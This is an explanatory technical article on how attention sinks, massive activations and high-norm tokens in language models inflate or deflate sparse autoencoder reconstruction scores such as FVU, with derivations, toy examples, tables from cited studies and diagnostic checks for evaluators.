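# How high-norm tokens and massive activations distort sparse autoencoder reconstruction error

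## Sparse autoencoders, attention sinks and massive activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that people can interpret. Researchers usually score an SAE by averaging its reconstruction error over many tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. In many models, though, about one token in a hundred has such a large activation that these tokens account for most of the average. The SAE can then score very well while reconstructing nearly all the text poorly, or score very badly because of a few tokens.

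### The residual stream and the SAE

Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The vector has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In most major models, each part first normalises its input by rescaling the vector to a standard length. This does not change the vector in the residual stream, which can therefore grow very long while the normalised inputs stay at an ordinary scale.

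An SAE takes the residual stream vector $x$ of one token at one layer and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ is how strongly that feature is active on this token. Nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. Researchers hope that each direction matches something the language model represents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten language models. Each SAE had four times as many features as its model had dimensions (3,072 features for GPT-2), and at most 64 features could be active on a token.

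L0, the average number of features active per token, measures how sparse the result is. The mean squared error (MSE) measures how faithful it is, as the squared distance between activation and reconstruction, averaged over $N$ tokens:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$$

MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so a value from one model means little for another. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) takes out the scale by dividing the total squared error by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean $\bar{x}$:

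$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always outputs the mean activation vector scores 1. Many papers report 1 − FVU as "variance explained". FVU is the total squared reconstruction error over all tokens divided by their total squared distance from the mean, not an average of per-token ratios, and this causes much of the distortion from high-norm tokens.

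Splice cost measures the effect of reconstruction on the language model's predictions rather than the error in the vectors. It is the increase in next-token prediction loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ at the chosen layer.

### Attention sinks

When a transformer processes a token, each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) distributes weight over that token and the ones before it. The weights must sum to one even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant, so the excess usually goes to a position with little content, most often the first.

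Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted to run models on endless text while keeping only recent tokens in memory. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens fell out of memory, and keeping just four initial tokens brought it back down. Those four tokens carry almost no meaning. Xiao and colleagues also trained two 160-million-parameter models under identical conditions, except that one had a dedicated extra token at the start of every training sample. Their training losses followed similar curves. In streaming, the model with the extra token needed only that token to stay stable, while the other needed several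 initial tokens.

Some tokenizers already put such a marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, before the text. If this token is moved, the attention sink can move with it. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports moving the BOS token to the sixteenth position in three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, an attention sink and massive activations appeared at the moved token from layer 1 on.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) emphasizes that a sink draws much attention but contributes little, so high attention alone does not make a token a sink. Federico Barbero and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that models develop sinks because a sink lets a head do almost nothing, which keeps the vectors of different tokens from blending. In Gemma 7B, a small change to the input altered the model's representations much more when the sink was absent.

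### Massive activations

Sink positions also tend to contain massive activations, a few individual numbers in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported and named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely define a massive activation as one whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. In LLaMA2-7B, a layer's output for a short sentence holds roughly 40,000 numbers, of which at most four meet this definition.

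| Model | Largest magnitude | Second largest | Median | Dimensions | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

GPT-2, like LLaMA2-13B, has massive activations only at the first token. Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B behave like Mixtral. These tests ran without a BOS token. When Sun, Chen and colleagues added one, the locations did not change in the two smaller LLaMA2 models, but some of Mixtral's massive activations moved to the BOS token. The affected positions therefore depend on both the model and its input format, so adding or removing the BOS token during evaluation may change them.

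The values of massive activations barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret these values as constants that the model stores in the residual stream and relies on, since setting them to zero severely degrades its predictions. They suggest that the first token is a convenient place for a constant because every later token can attend to it, and that periods and newlines are convenient because they carry little meaning that storing a constant could erase.

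A massive activation is a single number at one dimension and one position, whereas an outlier dimension is moderately large on almost every token. An SAE works on whole vectors, so the relevant unit is the high-norm token, a position whose vector is many times longer than the median one. All other positions are ordinary tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, the two massive activations alone give the first token a length of about 1,490, while a vector with all 5,120 entries at the median magnitude has a length of about 29. The gap in length between high-norm and ordinary tokens can be wide. In Qwen activations, Delisle and Tan dropped tokens longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median, and each cut-off removed about 0.8% of tokens, so almost no tokens were between 5 and 20 times the median length.

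*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out that the 2024 criterion's absolute threshold of 100 would miss massive activations in smaller models, which show the same pattern at lower values. The paper instead uses the ratio of the largest to the median magnitude at the sink position, which it locates separately in each model because it is not always the first. It also shows that the "fixed" dimensions can change between training runs. Three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their training seed had no top-three dimension in common. Within a single run the dimensions settle early, by about step 4,000 of 143,000 in Pythia-410m.

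### How a spike forms

Several papers from 2026 trace the process through the layers and agree on its outline. It begins with the first token, which can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it. The attention part of a layer therefore applies the same fixed linear map to that token whatever the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this map pushes the first token's vector toward a particular trigger direction. The identity of the token hardly matters. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike in first position, and the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. Periods and newlines reach the trigger direction in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

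Next, an early feed-forward block turns that alignment into a spike. The block multiplies two linear readings of its input together, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For the affected dimensions $k$, Sun, Canziani and colleagues approximate the output as

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k \,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is the trigger direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large gain. Since all the affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, they spike together and in nearly constant proportions. If one counts attention and feed-forward parts separately, Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks and the spike enters at block 4. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, likewise find one layer responsible in each model (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B), with the feed-forward block as the main driver and the normalisation just before it setting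 the scale.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the formula's assumption that the block's activation function passes its input through almost unchanged. Of the six models they checked, only LLaMA-2-7B came close to satisfying it. In their account, a single input dimension acts as the switch for massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is dimension 894, which had a value of 8.8 on the first token of one test sequence while every other dimension stayed below 2. When they fed the block random vectors, putting the largest value in dimension 894 produced massive activations, but putting it in dimension 0 or 1742 did not. In their analysis, the output for large inputs grows as the square of the switch dimension's value and points along one column, or a few similar columns, of the block's output matrix. The dispute changes little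 for scoring an SAE, since on either account the spike is a huge vector in a nearly fixed direction.

Once the spike is in the residual stream, it persists through the middle layers, because blocks only add to the stream and the middle blocks' contributions to the spiking dimensions are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the spike. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by writing the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens at block 62 of 64. Delisle and Tan took their activations from the middle layers, where the spike is present.

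Almost all of a spike token vector's length comes from a couple of entries, so normalising it to a standard length shrinks the other entries toward zero. The result is a sparse vector that is nearly the same for every spike token. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between different spike tokens approaches 1 after the early block. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each candidate token, and the spike tokens now all have practically the same key. In some heads, the queries are closer to that key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so those heads put their attention weight on the spike token. Shi and colleagues find that the sinks appear in the layer directly after the one that creates the spike.

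### Whether the spikes cause the sinks

That sequence makes the spike look like the cause of the sink. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether massive activations are a side effect of the architecture or serve a function. The experimental evidence is mixed.

Interventions on trained models partly support the claim that massive activations cause attention sinks. When Mao and colleagues forced the switch dimension of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B far enough negative, the massive activations vanished and the average share of attention on that token in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports a harsher test, on only eight sequences, which clamped the three largest spike dimensions at every layer. Attention on the BOS token fell from 0.675 to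 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, but it barely changed in GPT-2 (0.547 to 0.550) and rose in Pythia. GPT-2's sink does not depend on those dimensions, even though its spike appears two layers before the sink.

Training models from scratch separates attention sinks from massive activations more cleanly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. In the table, the sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that put much of their attention weight on the sink.

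| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Element-wise function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third rows have sinks without large spikes, and the last row has huge spikes with few sinks. Prediction quality is about the same in all three rows. The abstract of *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* similarly reports that deleting the sink token's value vector (the content that attention copies from it) can bring sinks back even when the massive activations are entirely suppressed.

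Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that attention sinks lead to massive activations, not the reverse. During training, gradient flows back to the first token from every later token that attends to it. Across the models they measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. Normalisation shrinks a gradient in proportion to the length of the vector it passes through, so a very long vector at the sink protects the rest of the network from this large gradient. If this is right, reducing the gradient by other means should remove the massive activations and leave the sinks, which is what happened when they modified training. McClendon and colleagues add that the damping depends on the length of the token's whole vector and not on any single dimension.

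The two findings are compatible, because a massive activation can arise during training in response to an attention sink and then maintain that sink in a trained Llama-type model. Neither finding makes attention a reliable guide to which tokens have high norms, so anyone evaluating an SAE should measure the norms directly. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in models combining full and linear attention, sink tokens rank lower and less consistently by magnitude than in ordinary transformers.

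### Long vectors in an average of squares

MSE and the numerator of FVU both add up squared reconstruction errors, so a token's contribution grows with the square of its error's length. An error that is small relative to a high-norm token can still be longer than an ordinary token's entire activation vector. High-norm tokens also lie very far from the mean, so they increase FVU's denominator too. Whether they raise or lower FVU overall depends on how well the SAE has learned to reconstruct them.

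An SAE can usually learn high-norm activation vectors well, because their spikes sit in the same few dimensions in nearly constant proportions, so the vectors all point in much the same direction. The first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, is then essentially the direction of the spike. Delisle and Tan found that the fraction of total activation variance along PC1 ($w_1$) ranged from 70% to 99.9% in the middle layers of their models. At the upper end of that range, an SAE that reconstructs PC1 accurately gets a low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest.

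## How a few positions control the averaged error

The numerator and denominator of FVU are both sums over tokens, so FVU splits exactly into contributions from different groups of tokens. It also splits by direction, into the part along PC1 and everything else. Splitting by token shows which positions control the score, and splitting by direction gives the usual correction.

### Splitting FVU by token

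Sort the tokens into groups, such as high-norm and ordinary. For each group $g$, let $D_g$ be the summed squared distance of its tokens from the overall mean $\bar{x}$, and let $E_g$ be their summed squared error. The group's own FVU is $E_g / D_g$. With $D$ for the sum of all the $D_g$,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_g E_g}{D} = \sum_g \frac{D_g}{D} \cdot \frac{E_g}{D_g}$$

Total FVU is an average of the groups' FVUs, weighted by each group's share of the squared distance from the mean. A group with 1% of the tokens and 99% of the squared distance gets 99% of the weight. MSE instead weights the groups' average errors by their token counts, so high-norm tokens can distort FVU badly while barely affecting MSE.

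In a toy example with 100 tokens, 99 are ordinary. Each ordinary token lies at squared distance 100 from the mean and has a squared error of 20, so FVU on ordinary tokens is 0.20. The remaining token has a high norm and lies at squared distance 1,000,000, which is 100 times as far from the mean as an ordinary token. Together, the ordinary tokens contribute 9,900 to the total squared distance and 1,980 to the total error. Only the error on the high-norm token varies in the table.

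| Squared error on the high-norm token | MSE | Total FVU | High-norm token's share of all error | Total FVU if the error on ordinary tokens halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.8 | 0.0021 | 5% | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 119.8 | 0.0119 | 83% | 0.0109 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,020 | 0.992 | 99.8% | 0.991 |

With an error of 100, the high-norm token adds almost nothing to the numerator of FVU but nearly everything to the denominator, so FVU comes out about a hundred times lower than on ordinary tokens. MSE barely changes (20.8 against 20). Halving the error on ordinary tokens still roughly halves FVU, so FVU would rank two SAEs correctly on the same activations. Only its absolute value and comparisons with other models are misleading.

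With an error of 10,000, the token accounts for 83% of the total error. The SAE still captures 99% of the token's squared distance, and the total FVU of 0.012 looks excellent. But halving the error on the other 99 tokens improves FVU by only 8%. A ranking of SAEs by FVU or MSE would mostly reflect their error on that one token.

If the SAE outputs the mean for the high-norm token, its error on that token is 1,000,000. FVU is then 0.99, about what an SAE that had learned nothing would get, even though the reconstruction of ordinary tokens has not changed.

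The last two cases have both occurred with real SAEs. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), a study of how long SAE features stay active in running text, scored SAEs on five language models. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. These were the first token of each text and sometimes one more, usually a digit in one corpus and the first content word in the other. (The study's score divides by squared length instead of squared distance from the mean, but the token split works the same way.) High-norm tokens also ruined the score of a GPT-2 SAE that Delisle and Tan trained without them. Its total FVU was 3.53 on all tokens, worse than always outputting the mean, but 0.093 on the tokens below the norm cut-off.

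The split is exact only if every group's distances are measured from the overall mean. Dividing a group's error by its variance around its own mean gives a different number. For high-norm tokens the difference can be very large, because their vectors are nearly identical and so lie close to their own mean. Suppose each token in a high-norm group has an error of 10,000 and a squared distance of 1,000,000 from the overall mean, but only 400 from the group's mean. The group's FVU is 0.01 using the overall mean and 25 using its own mean.

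In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) report that their standard SAE on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B explained 77% of the variance overall, but its variance explained on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors was −184 (where 1 is perfect). Part of this gap is a real failure, since the SAE's reconstructions of those tokens were 9.5 times as long as the originals. They attribute the mismatch between the two scores to the small variance within the top quarter, which they used as the denominator there. But if both scores pooled the same tokens, that variance could be at most about 0.5% of the overall variance, which is hard to believe for the quarter containing the longest vectors. They describe the overall score as computed per token and then aggregated, so the two scores may be averaged differently.

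### Splitting FVU by direction

The other split starts from the fact that a very long vector forces the data to have one dominant direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proves a bound on this effect. Let $M$ be the squared length of the long vector and $R$ the summed squared length of all the others. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, be the average squared cosine of the angle between the long vector and each of the others, weighted by the others' squared lengths. The single best direction then captures at least $M + \alpha R$ of the total squared length $M + R$, because it captures at least as much as the direction of the long vector, which captures all of $M$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of $R$.

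Their vectors are not centred, but the argument holds for any set of vectors, including activations with the mean subtracted. The best direction is then PC1, and its share of the variance is $w_1$:

$$w_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

In the toy case this gives $w_1 \ge 0.99$ even if no ordinary token aligns with the high-norm one. Real data contain many high-norm tokens, which reinforce a single direction because they are similar. An intervention by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues supports the causal reading. When they deleted what the first feed-forward block of Llama-3-8B writes to the BOS token, the token's norm stayed within about twice that of other tokens. An entropy that measures how evenly the total is spread across directions stayed at 0.4 to 0.5, whereas it normally falls to 0.02.

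Now let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1. Any error vector is the sum of a part along $v_1$ and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add. The same is true of $x - \bar{x}$. Call the FVU of the perpendicular parts the content FVU, meaning the FVU after projecting PC1 out of both the error and the activations, and call the FVU of the parallel parts $\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$. Then

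$$\text{FVU} = w_1 \, \text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\, \text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

This is again a weighted average, and content gets only the weight $1 - w_1$. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, the first term vanishes and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 - w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan call $1/(1 - w_1)$ the dominance factor, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. The factor is 10 when PC1 holds 90% of the variance, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%, so rounding matters at the top of that range. PC1's share in their Qwen-2.5-7B activations is 99.888%, which gives a factor of 893, and rounding the share to 99.9% raises the factor to 1,000.

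The shortcut fails badly if the SAE reconstructs PC1 poorly. Suppose for simplicity that the ordinary tokens in the toy example do not vary along PC1. If the SAE outputs the mean for the high-norm token, all of that token's error lies along PC1. Content FVU is then still 0.20, but dividing the total FVU of 0.992 by $1 - w_1$ gives about 101. Computing content FVU directly from the activations is more reliable and takes one projection, so the shortcut is useful only when a published FVU and a PC1 share are all that is available.

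A few tokens can still dominate content FVU, because projecting out PC1 removes the high-norm tokens' length from the denominator but leaves any error they have outside PC1 in the numerator. If the toy's high-norm token has an error of 10,000, entirely outside PC1, content FVU is 11,980 / 9,900, or 1.21, while the ordinary tokens are still at 0.20. Content FVU corrects for the inflated denominator, but detecting this problem also requires the token split.

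### Total and content FVU in nine models

The most systematic measurements come from Delisle and Tan, who studied ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama-3.1, two of Gemma-2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their main SAEs were all TopK SAEs, which keep the 64 most active features for each token and set the rest to zero. The training data were five million tokens of WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, with each entry cut to at most 128 tokens, the tokenizer's default special tokens kept, and padding excluded. They subtracted the mean, estimated PC1 from 50,000 training activations, and trained for 20,000 steps on squared error, with several random seeds per model.

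Evaluation used 200,000 tokens from the WikiText test split, on every model except Llama-3.1-70B. The results below are averages over three to five seeds.

| Model | PC1 share $w_1$ | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
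| Pythia-6.9B | 95.50% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.10% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.92% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

Error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of all the error, so the shortcut formula matched the measured ratio to within 0.2%.

Total FVU varies by a factor of 180 across these models, and content FVU by a factor of three. Qwen-2.5-7B has by far the best total FVU but the worst content FVU, and Pythia-70M has the best content FVU but the third-worst total FVU. Most of the spread in total FVU therefore reflects how dominant PC1 is in each model rather than differences between the SAEs.

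A baseline that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and ignored everything else would have a content FVU of 1 and a total FVU of $1 - w_1$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that total FVU would be 0.0011, so a single number per token would explain 99.89% of the variance. The trained SAE, with 14,336 features, explains 99.96%. In GPT-2, the baseline would explain 96.85%, and the SAE explains 99.56%.

The SAEs reconstructed content better than principal component analysis (PCA) in all nine models, so their content errors of 0.11 to 0.33 don't mean they failed. PCA describes activations by their directions of greatest variance, and Delisle and Tan used 64 coefficients per token outside PC1. Even when they picked the 64 largest coefficients separately for each token, PCA left 0.36 of the content variance unexplained in GPT-2 and 0.47 in Qwen-2.5-7B, while the SAEs left 0.14 and 0.32 on the same tokens. The ratio between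 the two errors was smallest in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The numbers in the table also depend on the choice of short pieces of text. Every piece has a first token and none is longer than 128, so first tokens make up at least 0.8% of the data. Longer pieces dilute them. In the toy case, ten times as many ordinary tokens per high-norm token would cut the high-norm share of squared distance from 99% to 91%, and raise total FVU from 0.002 to 0.018 with no change in the SAE. Delisle and Tan saw the same thing in a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M:

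| Length of text piece (tokens) | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The total error grew fivefold while the content error fell slightly. The longest pieces join several texts with separator tokens, so they differ from the shorter ones in more than length. A total FVU is hard to interpret without the length of the evaluation texts.

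The vision model DINOv2-base allows something closer to a controlled experiment. It splits an image into patches and treats them as tokens, and a few patches have very long vectors. Initially, PC1 held 96% of the variance, total FVU was 0.013 and content FVU was 0.343. Delisle and Tan then redirected the activity of 50 neurons from the patches to an added token that holds no part of the image, and trained new SAEs on the patches. The longest vector fell from 57 times the median length to 2.3 times, and PC1's share of the variance fell to 4%. Total FVU rose about thirtyfold, to 0.415, while content FVU rose only to 0.429. Very little of the rise in total FVU can therefore come from worse reconstruction of ordinary patches.

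### Which tokens hold the remaining error

The content scores above still pool all tokens, so, as in the toy example, a few high-norm tokens could be supplying much of the error outside PC1. Delisle and Tan published the data needed to check this for three models. They split the tokens by a norm cut-off specific to each model (752 for GPT-2, 526 for Pythia-1.4B and 2,848 for Qwen-2.5-7B) and gave each group's mean squared error outside PC1. The "share of error" column below is calculated from their table and does not appear in their paper. It multiplies each group's mean error by its share of tokens and divides by the total.

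| Model | Tokens | Share of tokens | Mean squared error outside PC1 | Share of error (calculated) | Active features aligned with PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | High-norm | 1.40% | 247 | 0.6% | 63.1 |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 98.60% | 576 | 99.4% | 2.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | High-norm | 2.87% | 159 | 1.2% | 62.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | 97.13% | 385 | 98.8% | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | High-norm | 1.88% | 21,004 | 26% | 63.2 |
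| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary | 98.12% | 1,167 | 74% | 26.9 |

Because the error along PC1 is negligible in these SAEs, these are effectively shares of the total error. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, high-norm tokens have smaller errors than ordinary tokens and contribute about 1% of the total, so they distort FVU almost entirely through its denominator. For these two models, MSE is a fair summary of the error on ordinary tokens, but total FVU is not. Content FVU corrects most of the distortion.

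In Qwen-2.5-7B, high-norm tokens distort the numerator as well. The error on a high-norm token is 18 times that on an ordinary one, so fewer than 2% of the tokens supply about a quarter of all the error. These errors are still small relative to the vectors, since an error of 21,004 is under 0.3% of the squared length of a vector right at the cut-off. This is a milder form of the toy example's middle row, and neither MSE nor content FVU cleanly measures the reconstruction of ordinary tokens here. The paper doesn't split the error this way for the other six models, so their numerators may or may not be distorted too.

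The SAE trains on the same sum of squared errors, so it also devotes its features to the positions that contribute most to that sum. The last column of the table shows that on a high-norm token, about 63 of the 64 active features have a direction partly aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine of at least 0.01), which leaves almost none for anything else about the token. This hardly affects ordinary tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, where they use one to three such features, but in Qwen-2.5-7B they use 27 of their 64.

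In Qwen-2.5-7B, training with a PC1 bypass, so that the SAE never has to reconstruct PC1, reduced the error outside PC1 by 15% on ordinary tokens and by 88% on high-norm tokens. Overall, content FVU fell by 34%, from 0.330 to 0.218, but the 1.9% of tokens above the cut-off accounted for two thirds of that improvement. The gain on ordinary text is therefore likely to be closer to 15% than 34%.

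## Checking whether a model and layer are affected

An evaluator can tell whether a layer has this problem without training or loading an SAE. Four measurements on a few tens of thousands of tokens are enough: the activation norm at each position, the ratio of the largest norm to the median, the PC1 share, and the correlation between PC1 and the norm. The texts should have the same length limit and special tokens as in the SAE's evaluation, because both affect the result. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of 77% with the default BOS token and 9% without it.

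Numerical precision also matters because the largest half-precision (16-bit) number is 65,504. Squaring an entry of 256 or more therefore overflows, and many massive activations exceed 256. Delisle and Tan computed their covariances in double precision.

### Norm against position

The first step is to plot the norm of the residual stream vector, on a logarithmic scale, against token position for about a hundred texts. At an unaffected layer, the points form a single band. Isolated points far above the band, at the first position or elsewhere, suggest that the layer is affected. The plot should show individual tokens, because averaging over texts hides high-norm tokens whose position varies.

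Checking only the first position can miss massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B, run without a BOS token, had them at the first full stop and not at the first token. With a BOS token at the start, they appeared at the BOS token and no longer at the full stop. With the BOS token inserted after the full stop, they appeared at both.

The plot should also cover the full length of the evaluation texts. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined long reasoning outputs and found that some tokens in DeepSeek-14B became sinks only in the middle layers, at positions as late as 1,120 and 2,768. Not all models do this. The paper identified these sinks by their attention weights, which are an unreliable guide to norms, and a plot that stops at token 128 would not show whether the vectors at these late positions have high norms.

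### Ratio of the largest norm to the median

How large a ratio should worry an evaluator depends on how common the long vectors are. Suppose a fraction $f$ of tokens lie $r$ times as far from the mean as an ordinary token does. Their share of the total squared distance, and so their weight in FVU, is

$$\frac{f r^2}{f r^2 + 1 - f}$$

If one token in 100 has a high norm, this share is 8% at $r = 3$, 50% at $r = 10$ and 80% at $r = 20$. If only one token in 2,000 has a high norm, the share reaches 50% at an $r$ of about 45. With one high-norm token per text, $r = 10$ is therefore serious for texts of 100 tokens but fairly harmless for texts of 2,000. The norm ratio can be used in place of $r$ as long as the mean vector is short compared with the vectors.

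Activations from layer 30 of Qwen3-8B fit the formula well. Delisle and Tan found that 0.82% of token activations there were more than 10 times as long as the median, and almost none were more than 20 times as long. For those values, the formula gives a PC1 share between 45% and 77%, and the measured share was 75%. At layers 7 and 18, the same tokens had activations more than 20 times the median length, and the PC1 share was over 99%.

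The maximum comes from a single token, so it also helps to count the tokens with norms above five times the median. The formula uses the ratio of vector lengths, but many published ratios compare single numbers within the vectors. For example, *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) divides the largest absolute value in a layer's output by the median absolute value. For LLaMA2-13B that gives about 3,200, while the first token's vector is only about 50 times as long as a typical one.

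### PC1 share on centred activations

The PC1 share is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the mean-subtracted activations, divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues. Without subtracting the mean, the top direction may simply be the mean vector, which doesn't measure how the activations vary.

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 accurately, total FVU understates content FVU by the dominance factor $1/(1 - w_1)$. This factor is 1.1 at a PC1 share of 10% and 2 at 50%. As a rule of thumb, total FVU is a reasonable measure of content below 10% and a poor one above 50%. In between, it can still be used to rank SAEs trained on the same activations if high-norm tokens don't dominate the error.

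### Whether PC1 follows the norm

A high PC1 share does not prove that high-norm tokens caused it. To test this, one can project each centred activation onto PC1 and correlate the result with the token's norm. Delisle and Tan did this for 65,535 activations from layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B and found a correlation above 0.999, both over all tokens and separately for the 862 first positions and for the rest. In this layer, the PC1 coefficient carries almost the same information as the vector's length.

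A few extreme points can produce a high correlation on their own. If 1% of tokens are 50 times longer than the rest and lie along PC1, the correlation will be close to 1 regardless of the ordinary tokens. The correlation is still adequate for this check, which asks only whether the long vectors created PC1. A high PC1 share with a low correlation is the worrying result, because PC1 may then carry information about the text that content FVU would leave out of the score.

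Delisle and Tan also used linear regressions to test what PC1 carries. In Pythia-1.4B, the PC1 coefficient alone explained 5% of the variation in how uncertain the model was about the next token, while the rest of the activation explained 74%. For how common the current token was, the figures were 0.2% and 93%. Llama-3.1-8B was a partial exception, since PC1 explained 32% of the variation in how surprising the next token was and everything else explained 19%. The norm alone explained just as much as PC1, so PC1 probably just marks the BOS token, after which the model has to predict a text's first word without any context.

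### The answer changes with the layer

A result for one layer does not apply to the others. Delisle and Tan measured every layer of Pythia-160M, and of three copies with random, untrained weights, on 65,705 activations. The last column of the table is calculated from the PC1 share.

| Activations | PC1 share | Second component's share | PC1 share, untrained copies | Dominance factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
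| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5–4.9% | 1.1 |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.2% | 4.4–4.6% | 1.1 |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 4.2–4.9% | 1.3 |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.9–5.0% | 2.5 |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 3.8–4.9% | 14 |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.6% | 15 |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.4% | 13 |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 1.2% | 4.1–4.5% | 7.9 |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 2.0% | 4.1–4.6% | 4.6 |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 4.0–4.5% | 1.8 |
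| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 1.9% | 4.1–4.4% | 2.8 |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9–4.1% | 1.1 |

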